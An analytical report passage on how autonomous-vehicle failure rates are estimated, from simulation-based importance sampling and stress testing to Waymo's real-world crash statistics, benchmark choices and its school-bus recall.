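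This is the source of the claim that the method is 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* gives the saving as 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, which is between the simulation and track results.

The evidence for the lower end of the range is much better. For the 400-metre highway, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests with realistic traffic and 3.15 million with trained traffic. The weighted crash rates, mix of crash types and impact speeds all agreed. Without retraining, the same trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model, which is useful to developers who change their software often.

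No one checked the higher figure, 100,000, by driving 25 million laps of a test track. Feng and colleagues also simplified the traffic models for the track tests, because even the faster method would have needed around 10,000 laps with the full models. The figure of 100,000 therefore comes from an easier problem than the figure of 1,000.

The trained traffic on the 400-metre highway made crashes about 20,000 times more frequent, raising the rate from 1.58 × 10^−7 to 3.21 × 10^−3 per run, but the test became only 2,100 times faster. Because the crashes had unequal weights in the estimate, the faster method needed about 290 of them to reach the required precision, compared with about 30 in plain simulation.

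Every comparison in the table is with simulated traffic. The experiments show that the method reproduces the simulator's result with far fewer runs, but they don't show whether that result is right for a car on a public road.

### Finding failures without measuring their rate

Developers often want to find and fix a failure, and don't need to know how often it occurs. Adaptive stress testing is designed for this. It uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely series of disturbances that ends in a crash. The disturbances might be errors in the car's estimates of where nearby cars are. The search gets more reward for more probable disturbances, and a penalty when a run ends without a crash. The penalty is smaller if the cars nearly touched, so the search can improve before it finds its first crash.

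Researchers had mostly tried such methods on simple academic planners. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied two of them to a commercial planner for driverless trucks. The team came from Stanford University and the trucking company Torc Robotics. In their simulated scene, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while random errors distort the truck's estimate of its position.

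| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | None |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

The last method trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, uses it to produce new ones, and repeats. It found only nine collisions, but they involved more probable errors and were more varied. Adaptive stress testing tended to find one kind of failure repeatedly.

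Both methods deliberately chose errors that would cause a crash, so neither percentage is a failure rate. Only the 2,000 plain runs put a direct upper bound on the rate. By the 3 / r rule, they show with 95% confidence that the truck collides in fewer than 0.15% of such scenes, if the simulation is realistic. This is a weak bound because trucks encounter the manoeuvre constantly.

Warner and colleagues chose an error model meant to be at least as bad as any sensor that meets its specification, and argued that a real truck should do as well or better. But they drew the errors from a bell curve centred on zero, and a collision required the errors to stay on one side for some time. Independent random errors rarely do that, while a badly aligned camera consistently errs in the same direction. A sensor with small but persistent errors could therefore be more dangerous than the model suggests.

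The search was still useful for diagnosis. Warner and colleagues grouped the errors that led to collisions into three patterns, and when they fed the patterns back into the simulator, they reproduced collisions in every scenario they tried. Three patterns are much easier for an engineer to work on than hundreds of separate crashes.

Near misses can also lead testers to failures. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes a tool that searches crash-free simulations for moments when another road user nearly crossed the car's path, and reruns them with small changes, such as a faster vehicle or a different steering angle. The tool exposed more than twice as many failures as choosing moments at random. As with adaptive stress testing, the number of failures it finds depends on how extensively it searches, so that number can't be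 converted into a failure rate per mile.

### Two other routes to a rare rate

Subset simulation does estimate a rate, by breaking one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. A tester might first measure how often another car comes within five metres, then how often those runs get within three metres, and so on down to contact. At each stage, the tester discards the runs that didn't get close enough and starts new variations from the ones that did. If there are seven stages and one run in ten passes each, then

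p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10^−7

If the stages were independent, 6,300 runs at each stage would give an error of about 10%, for a total of 44,000 runs instead of a billion. In practice, the variations resemble the runs they came from, so the tester needs more than 44,000.

The stages have to lead towards the failure. A measure based on distance works for a car that follows too closely, but works badly for the crash in San Francisco, where the danger to the Cruise car came from a collision in the next lane. Moments before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, a tester using this measure might have discarded the run as safe.

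In *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues discussed 17 testing papers with 21 practitioners at a large carmaker. The practitioners said they already used techniques like subset simulation, but that the number of variables in a driving scene was a key limitation.

Extreme value theory estimates crash rates from near misses without simulating any crashes. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For driving, suppose a near miss is any moment when a car is less than one second from a collision. Let y be the number of seconds by which it falls short of that one second, so that y = 1 is a crash. For a wide range of distributions, the chance that a near miss is at least as bad as y is approximately

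(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The tester fits both numbers to recorded near misses and then calculates the chance at y = 1.

The result depends heavily on ξ. Say a car has a near miss every 1,000 miles and σ is 0.1:

| ξ | Share of near misses that are crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | None | No crashes at all |
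| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 22 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 million |

After 100,000 miles the tester would have about 100 near misses, enough to estimate ξ with a standard error of about 0.1. All three rows would be consistent with the data. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about ten million miles.

The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This fits late braking, which causes both. But a car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't brake at all, and its near misses with other cars contain little information about how often that happens.

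### The October 2026 assessment

The Michigan group has since built importance sampling into a complete test that an outside body could run on a finished driving system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Part II* (2026) applies it to a newer version of Autoware. An earlier version of this work, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), had already reported the same simulated Autoware laps.

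The assessment has two parts. The competency test resembles a driving test, with 14 set situations and several levels of difficulty in each. The tester leaves out cases too hard for human drivers, and a system fails a situation if it has even one collision. Autoware passed six of the 14. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it hit pedestrians crossing elsewhere 79% of the time. The tester had given it the exact positions of everything around it, so the failures came from its planning and prediction.

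The second part estimates a crash rate for Autoware, which drove about 3,500 simulated laps of the Mcity track among background cars, some of which made dangerous manoeuvres more often than usual. After weighting the results to correct for this, the estimate was 3.01 × 10^−3 crashes per mile, or one every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the rate for Michigan drivers.

The laps also exposed failures that nobody had listed. At a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path around an encroaching car and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, so a predefined scenario could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the Michigan group reported it.

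The exercise provides less evidence of the method's value for testing a good driving system. At one crash every 330 miles, plain simulation would have reached the precision of the 2023 experiments in about 10,000 miles, which is few enough to simulate easily. Importance sampling is most useful when crashes are thousands of times rarer, and a driving system that good might fail in ways that the test traffic doesn't make more frequent. When the simulator chooses a dangerous manoeuvre, it uses a model of a human driver to predict whether the car under test will crash. If the driving system has a weakness that people don't share, the simulator may barely increase the frequency of the situations that expose it. The tester could then get a misleadingly precise result, as in the earlier example of two crash types.

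Estimates can also vary greatly with the set-up. The 2023 track results imply that the older Autoware system crashed about once per 700,000 tests at Mcity. Both the software and the traffic models had changed by the later assessment, and nobody has published a test that separates their effects.

### Precise and six times too low

Suppose a simulator gives a failure probability of 10^−7 per mile, with a random error of 10%. On real roads, the system also fails in a way that the simulator doesn't model, such as losing track of people partly hidden by steam from a manhole. If this adds 5 × 10^−7 per mile, the true rate is 6 × 10^−7. A hundred times as many runs would reduce the random error to 1%, but the estimate would still be six times too low.

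Importance sampling can't correct for a failure that is missing from the simulator, because that failure has zero probability in both the realistic and the test traffic. In the Michigan papers, "unbiased" means that the faster test gives the same result, on average, as testing in the simulator's realistic traffic.

Real driving can reveal the discrepancy. Over ten million miles, the simulator predicts one failure on average, while the true rate would produce six. The chance of seeing four or more would be about 85%, compared with only 2% if the simulator were right. Ruling out smaller omissions takes more miles. To show with 95% confidence that all the failure types missing from the simulator add no more than 10^−7 failures per mile, a fleet must drive 30 million real miles without encountering any of them. Simulation can therefore replace the miles needed to measure known types of failure,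 but bounding the total rate still requires real miles to cover the other types. RAND's calculation of how many test miles are needed applies to those real miles.

The Michigan group compared its simulator with reality. Simulated human-driven cars crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the types of crash were similar. At each moment, every simulated driver has some chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjusted the probabilities of such errors until the simulated crashes matched crash statistics, so the agreement is limited evidence that the simulator is accurate. An independent check would be to predict crashes in a city whose records they hadn't used.

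Even a perfect model of human crashes would leave much out. The 2023 experiments varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, two of the six kinds of condition in a standard scheme that also includes weather. Both sets of experiments gave Autoware the positions of other vehicles directly, bypassing cameras and lidar. Liu and colleagues describe the gap between simulation and reality as one of the most significant challenges for their method.

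The practitioners in Song and colleagues' review had similar doubts. They rated the credibility of simulation 4.2 out of 5 for importance and urgency, near the top score of 4.4, and often questioned whether generated scenes were realistic. They were sceptical of a method that alters individual pixels, because a real camera might never record such an image. But they found a study of misleading patterns on pedestrians' clothing highly relevant, because they had seen clothing blend into the background and hide a pedestrian from a car. That failure would never occur in a simulator that supplies every pedestrian's exact position.

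### Simulators built on world models

Developers now train simulators on recordings of traffic instead of writing all the rules by hand. These simulators can reproduce hesitation, impatience and other habits that engineers might not think to include. But like driving systems, they have few examples of the seconds before a crash to learn from, because crashes are rare.

Generative world models draw on a wider range of data. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive scenes. The simulator produces camera and lidar data, so it can test perception as well as planning. One demonstration begins with a recording of a real event, then switches to generated images as Waymo's car avoids a vehicle going the wrong way.

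A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that traditional simulators are "constrained by the on-road data they collect", while the company's new simulator can explore situations the fleet never observed. The new simulator uses Genie 3, which learned from a very large and varied set of videos. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* mentions tornadoes and encounters with elephants among the simulated scenarios.

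This probably helps considerably with finding failures. Developers can test whether the car stops for an elephant on the road without ever having recorded one there, and a model trained on videos from around the world may produce situations that no engineer would have listed.

It helps less with estimating their rate. Importance sampling needs P(x), the probability of each situation on real roads, and the videos people record and share don't reflect those probabilities well. Elephants and tornadoes are surely far more common in video collections than on the streets of Phoenix, while dull but dangerous things, such as a faded lane marking at dusk, are probably less common.

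The generated sensor data also need checking. Ordinary videos contain no lidar measurements, so the model must predict what a laser would return from an object that no Waymo car has scanned. If it makes the elephant slightly too easy to detect, the car may pass the simulated test but fail to detect a real elephant. Engineers can compare generated and real data for common objects, and Waymo has reconstructed real crashes in simulation, but they have no real data for situations the fleet has never encountered.

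## Waymo's crash record over 271 million driverless miles

Waymo has now driven far enough to measure directly some of its failure rates on real roads, which simulation can't establish. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Almost none of this evidence existed when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020.

### What Waymo could show before launch

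Waymo requires that the software it releases pose no unreasonable risk. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one of the checks. Engineers assemble simulated scenarios for an operating domain and run the candidate software on each. They record whether the car collides and how likely the collision is to seriously injure someone, then compare the combined scores with acceptance criteria. After release, Waymo monitors whether the cars perform as well as it assumed when it approved the software, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

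Waymo presents such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 that sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover, including hazards, testing and monitoring after launch. The standard requires developers to support their claims with evidence but sets no maximum failure rate or required number of test miles.

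Waymo could calculate a bound from its test driving. In 2019 its cars drove 6.1 million miles in autonomous mode and had 18 collisions. Simulations of what the cars would have done if the safety driver had not taken over added 29 more. All 47 had a low risk of injury. By the 3 / r rule, 6.1 million miles without a serious injury support an upper limit of one serious-injury crash per two million miles, about five times Waymo's estimate of the rate for human drivers in Phoenix.

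In 2021, Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers also simulated fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's software in place of human drivers (*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*). They began with all 107 fatal crashes there from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know what the work was for, reconstructed the 91 crashes for which there were enough records and the road had not changed. After the researchers excluded crashes involving roads or vehicles that the software couldn't handle, 72 crashes remained, with 91 drivers to replace.

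Of these drivers, 52 had started the crash by doing something unexpected, such as running a red light. Waymo's software avoided a collision in all 52 cases. The other 39 had to respond to someone else's mistake:

- In 20 cases, the software avoided a collision by slowing or adjusting early.
- In 12, it avoided one by braking or steering hard.
- In four, it collided with a vehicle at an intersection.
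- In three, another vehicle hit it from behind, as in the original crash.

Avoiding a drunk driver's crash is a low standard, so a second study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compared the software with a model of an attentive driver. The modelled driver is never impaired, always has their eyes on the danger, and has response times fitted to recordings of real drivers. The model brakes at up to 8.3 m/s² and takes 0.28 seconds to reach that level. Uber's car in Tempe had a lower braking limit and took 1.4 seconds to reach it.

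The researchers used the 16 cases that had required hard braking or steering. The model took over from Waymo's software when the danger arose, starting from the same speed and position. It avoided 10 collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 12. The model removed 84% of the risk of serious injury in the original crashes, compared with 93% for the software.

The difference of two collisions is weak evidence, because if the two were equally good and their outcomes differed in only two cases, both cases would favour Waymo a quarter of the time. Waymo's software had the lower injury risk in all six cases where either of them crashed. This is stronger evidence, because it would happen by chance about one time in 64.

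Neither study gives a numerical bound on the failure rate. Avoiding all 52 collisions limits the share that the software would fail to avoid to about 6%, but only among crashes like these. To turn that share into failures per mile, engineers would also need to know how often the software gets into dangerous situations that human drivers don't. A set of human crashes can't include such situations, like the one Uber's software created in Tempe. The researchers also simulated only the first collision in each crash, so they would have left out a collision like the one in which a Cruise car hit a woman whom another car had already hit.

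Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the release process. Developers can judge a system hazard by hazard or by its overall crash rate, but nobody has established how the criteria for individual hazards relate to the overall crash rate.

### Three serious crashes where humans would have had 58

The record since launch is much easier to interpret. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over 220.6 million miles through the end of March. In the update through the end of June, the reduction was 95%, or 55 fewer crashes.

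The number of crashes behind these percentages is tiny. If 55 crashes are 94.82% of the expected number, the unrounded figure on Waymo's page, then

expected crashes = 55 / 0.9482 ≈ 58

and Waymo had three. To find a 95% interval for a count of three, take the highest average that would still produce three or fewer crashes 2.5% of the time, which is 8.8. The lowest average that would produce three or more 2.5% of the time is 0.62. Dividing both by the expected number gives the range of plausible reductions. The same calculation works for earlier editions of Waymo's page.

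| Record up to | Driverless miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 171 million | 38 | 3 | 92% | 77% to 98% |
| March 2026 | 221 million | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The reduction grew because Waymo drove another 100 million miles without another serious crash. A system with the same failure rate as before would have had a 17% chance of doing equally well, so this isn't evidence that the software improved. The count could also rise later, because Waymo identifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication.

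Even at the unfavourable end of the interval, Waymo's cars have one serious crash per 31 million miles, compared with one per 4.7 million for human drivers. This bounds the crash rate, but the evidence came years after launch. Even showing that the rate was no worse than the human one required at least 14 million miles without a serious crash, a distance Waymo didn't reach until 2024.

Counts of less serious crashes are larger and therefore more precise. Waymo's cars were in about 183 crashes with a reported injury, compared with 1,024 expected for human drivers, and about 80 in which an airbag went off, compared with 437. At intersections they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. The reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes was much smaller, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them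 the other driver hits the Waymo car, and better software can prevent only some of those collisions.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. In July 2026, for example, a car in Los Angeles hit a woman pushing a cart across the street and then swerved into a Waymo car, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Waymo would count this as a serious crash because it classifies crashes by the worst injury anyone suffers in the whole sequence. The human benchmark follows the same rule, so the comparison is fair, but the count doesn't measure how often the software fails. It includes crashes the software didn't cause and excludes dangerous driving that happened to hurt nobody, such as the violations behind Waymo's recalls over school buses and construction zones.

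### Deaths

Serious crashes are frequent enough to estimate their rate usefully from 271 million miles, but deaths are too rare. If nobody had died in any crash involving a Waymo car, the 3 / r rule would give an upper limit of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. The American rate that RAND used was 1.09, so even a record with no deaths would not quite have shown that Waymo's cars were no more deadly than average.

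The record isn't perfect, although available accounts don't blame Waymo's software for any of these three fatal crashes.

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a fast-moving vehicle hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. The crash killed a passenger in another car, and a dog. Shaban reported that it was the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.
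- In Tempe in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo that had slowed to turn right and was yielding to a pedestrian. The rider fell into the road. Waymo's own report to regulators, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes the first impact. Another car then ran over the rider and fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).
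- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo (Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*). The Waymo was in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The Dallas crash, which began much as Cruise's did, isn't in Waymo's comparison because it happened after the June cut-off and Dallas isn't yet one of the five areas covered. The other two crashes fit Waymo's definition of a serious crash and should be among the three it counts.

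Two fatal crashes in 271 million miles support an upper limit of 2.3 per 100 million miles. A fair human benchmark has to count vehicles in fatal crashes, not deaths, and exclude freeways. Data from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, put that figure at about 2.2 per 100 million miles for the regions where Waymo first operated. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. This result is encouraging but inconclusive, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to report deaths separately.

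### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The figure of 58 expected serious crashes is an estimate, and so is every percentage based on it. Waymo starts with police records of crashes in the counties where it operates and government estimates of how far people drive there. It leaves out freeways and non-passenger vehicles, and makes several other choices that affect the result.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The mileage figure for human drivers includes every car's miles, so a collision between two of them has to count twice. In 2022, police nationwide recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the lower figure would make them look nearly twice as bad relative to human drivers as they are.

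Waymo also raises its human benchmark for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes or airbag deployments. If some of those also go unreported, the comparison slightly understates Waymo's reduction.

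In March 2025, Waymo (2025) began weighting the benchmark by area, so that neighbourhoods where its cars drive most count most. Crash rates are generally higher in dense districts, where people often want taxis. The choice of area greatly affects the benchmark in San Francisco but has little effect in some other cities. The table compares Waymo's benchmark with IIHS's injury-crash rate for human drivers across whole urban regions.

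| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Waymo's benchmark | Without the under-reporting adjustment | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The Phoenix and Los Angeles figures almost match. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times the IIHS rate even without the adjustment for under-reporting, probably in large part because the IIHS region includes Oakland and quieter surrounding areas. If Waymo used the IIHS rate for San Francisco and adjusted it for under-reporting, its reduction there would fall from 90% to 64%. Waymo's benchmark is probably more accurate, since most of its driving there has been in the dense city, but the choice of benchmark affects the result more than any other choice. The benchmark has already fallen as Waymo's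 service has spread around the Bay Area, from 7.25 in March 2026 to 6.71 in June.

The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, because nobody publishes human drivers' mileage by the hour. Crash rates are higher late at night, so this may also bias the comparison against Waymo if its cars do a larger share of their driving then than human drivers do.

The benchmark also describes average drivers, not the careful and competent drivers of the British legal standard. Waymo says it can't build a benchmark for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. But even if careful and competent drivers had only a quarter as many serious crashes as average drivers, they would have had about 14 over Waymo's distance, still well above the 8.8 at the top of Waymo's interval.

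### The IIHS count

In July 2026 IIHS published a comparison that avoids Waymo's adjustment for under-reporting. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, asked which robotaxi crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They started with 1,692 records in NHTSA's database from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They dropped incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation off, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside entering a parking lot. They also dropped two that had no usable description.

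The researchers read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes. At least two of the three had to agree on how to code each crash, and they discussed any disagreements. They judged that 22% of the crashes were definitely or possibly worth reporting. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%).

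| Region | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly higher than the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes, far too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so Waymo could have been far safer than human drivers there or nearly four times as dangerous. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

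The reduction in San Francisco was only 35%, perhaps partly because police in the region record fewer minor crashes, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. More than half of the human crashes on record there caused an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Waymo (2025) also warns that police-reported crash rates in California are hard to compare with those elsewhere. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figures show a 76% reduction in San Francisco.

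The study's main weakness is that its result depends on the researchers' judgement about what people report. The database contained 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that met the other criteria.

| Waymo crashes counted | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| The 64 that people would definitely or possibly report | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| The 25 that people would definitely report | 0.50 | 88% lower |

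The first row isn't a fair comparison, because Waymo had to report even light contact and human drivers don't. Still, the table shows how much the filtering matters. Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements of which crashes were reportable against the database's notes on police involvement. Police had been involved in 68% of the crashes judged definitely reportable, 42% of those judged possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. The middle row is therefore probably about right, or makes Waymo look slightly worse than it is.

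The researchers also couldn't match human mileage to the exact areas where Waymo operated, and some of the official mileage figures changed suspiciously in 2024. They say the main results held up when they tested for this. The method won't last because the number of crashes is growing too fast for people to keep reading the descriptions.

### Company data, software versions, slow streets and empty cars

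Waymo's employees wrote most of the research behind its figures, which is a reason for suspicion. Waymo replies that journals have peer-reviewed its methods and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. The IIHS study is stronger evidence because it used a different method and still found a large reduction. It isn't fully independent, because it relied on Waymo's own mileage figures and two of its authors had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist of good practice for such studies. But for Waymo's injury rate to equal the benchmark, its true mileage would have to be only about a fifth of what it claims.

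A harder objection to answer is that the 271 million miles combine many versions of the software and several generations of hardware, so the overall crash rate is an average that may not match the rate of any one version. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, that splitting the data would reduce statistical power, and that researchers routinely pool data from different versions of other safety technology, such as automatic braking.

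The reply is reasonable for judging whether Waymo's service has prevented injuries so far, but less reasonable for judging the version now on the road. Suppose a bad release had serious crashes at ten times Waymo's average rate and ran for a week, about four million miles. It would have a 64% chance of causing none, in which case the combined count of serious crashes wouldn't change.

Waymo could test versions separately for some purposes. At four million miles a week, one version would need three or four weeks without a serious crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers. It would need about five months to match the pooled record's bound of one per 31 million miles, and 16 months to complete RAND's shortest test for deaths.

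Critics also note that robotaxis spend much of their time on slow streets. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human crashes. Both benchmarks exclude freeways, and Waymo's also matches the neighbourhoods where its cars drive. Neither separates fast main roads from nearby side streets, so a car that uses side streets more often than human drivers do could look safer than it is. Nobody can say how much of the reduction this explains without data on human mileage by speed limit.

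About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Crashes with empty cars caused no reported injury 81% of the time, compared with 55% for occupied cars. If they had injured people as often as crashes with occupied cars, Waymo's reduction in crashes with a known or possible injury would have been about 66% instead of 75%. Waymo notes that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes.

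Empty driving also affects the comparison because a car may have to drive extra miles to reach a passenger. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its injury crashes per mile of passenger travel would be double the published rate, and the 82% reduction would shrink to 64% when compared with humans driving alone.

### New cities, freeways and other companies

Waymo's combined record mostly describes three places. The expected numbers below come from its rounded rates for each city.

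| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92 million | 9 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82 million | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67 million | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21 million | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 9 million | 1.9 | 0 |

A system no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of avoiding all serious crashes in Atlanta. The Atlanta record alone therefore doesn't establish that the serious crash rate is below the human rate, although it shows large reductions in injury and airbag crashes.

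The results may still carry over to similar cities, because human injury rates in Waymo's benchmark vary more than threefold between the five areas, while Waymo's own rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes, thinks the consistency between locations strengthens the conclusions. A company entering a sixth city could use Waymo's rate as a forecast and check it quickly. After five million miles, it should have had three or four injury crashes, compared with about 19 at the average human rate in Waymo's benchmark. Until then, the forecast is an informed guess, and it would be a poor one for a city with snowy winters, because none of the five areas gets much snow.

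The combined record also leaves out the newest cities, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. This is statistically sensible, but those cities are where the software is most likely to encounter something new. Leaving them out hasn't obviously made the results look better. When Waymo excluded Atlanta and Mountain View in September 2025, it had no reported crashes in Atlanta and two in Mountain View, neither of which injured anyone.

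Waymo's record can't be used to bound the error rate on freeways, because Waymo excludes them from both sides of the comparison and says it has driven only limited distances on them. Pedestrians and cross traffic are rarer on freeways, but a car at 65 mph has more than three times the energy it has at 35 mph, and stopping in its lane when the software can't handle a situation is much more dangerous there.

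Waymo's record is even weaker evidence about another company's cars. The IIHS researchers counted 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that people would definitely or possibly have reported to the police. Cruise claimed a little over five million miles by the time it stopped. That would be about eight crashes per million miles, six times Waymo's rate and well above the human rate in San Francisco. The figure is rough, and Cruise drove mostly in that city, but two companies with the same level of automation can evidently have very different failure rates.

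Outsiders can't make this comparison properly for most companies because the law requires them to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. The researchers want NHTSA to require every company to report its miles by month and location, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones.

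## Waymo's recalls over school buses and construction zones

Waymo's recalls cover some dangerous driving that hurt nobody and so is missing from its crash record. A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA that a product has a safety defect and needs a remedy. Waymo owns its cars, so it can apply the remedy itself, usually by updating their software or restricting where they drive.

### Passing stopped school buses

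American drivers must stop for a school bus when it flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign to pick up or drop off children. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached one from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side, passing near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars had driven about 120 million miles by the time of the incident, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that there had been similar incidents.

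School buses in Austin carry cameras that film cars passing the stop arm. The district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymos, but after the news from Atlanta, district police checked the footage and found several, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating for about eight hours a day, around the start and end of school. Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

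Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars in December 2025 and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and drove it on to clear the road. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and all the cars received a fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

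In its letter, the district complained that five violations had happened after 5 November. These are weak evidence against the fix because some cars did not have it yet. Later violations are stronger evidence. On 1 December, a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

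That month the district tried to help by providing seven buses of different makes for a four-hour session in a parking lot, where Waymo brought two cars. Two or three more violations followed. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired article reporting that the effort had failed. Travis Pickford of the district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

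By late January 2026 the Austin count had reached at least 24, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, five more than in the November letter after roughly six more weeks of term. If the old pace had continued, we would expect about nine more, with about a 12% chance of five or fewer. So the fix may have helped, as Waymo said it had, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

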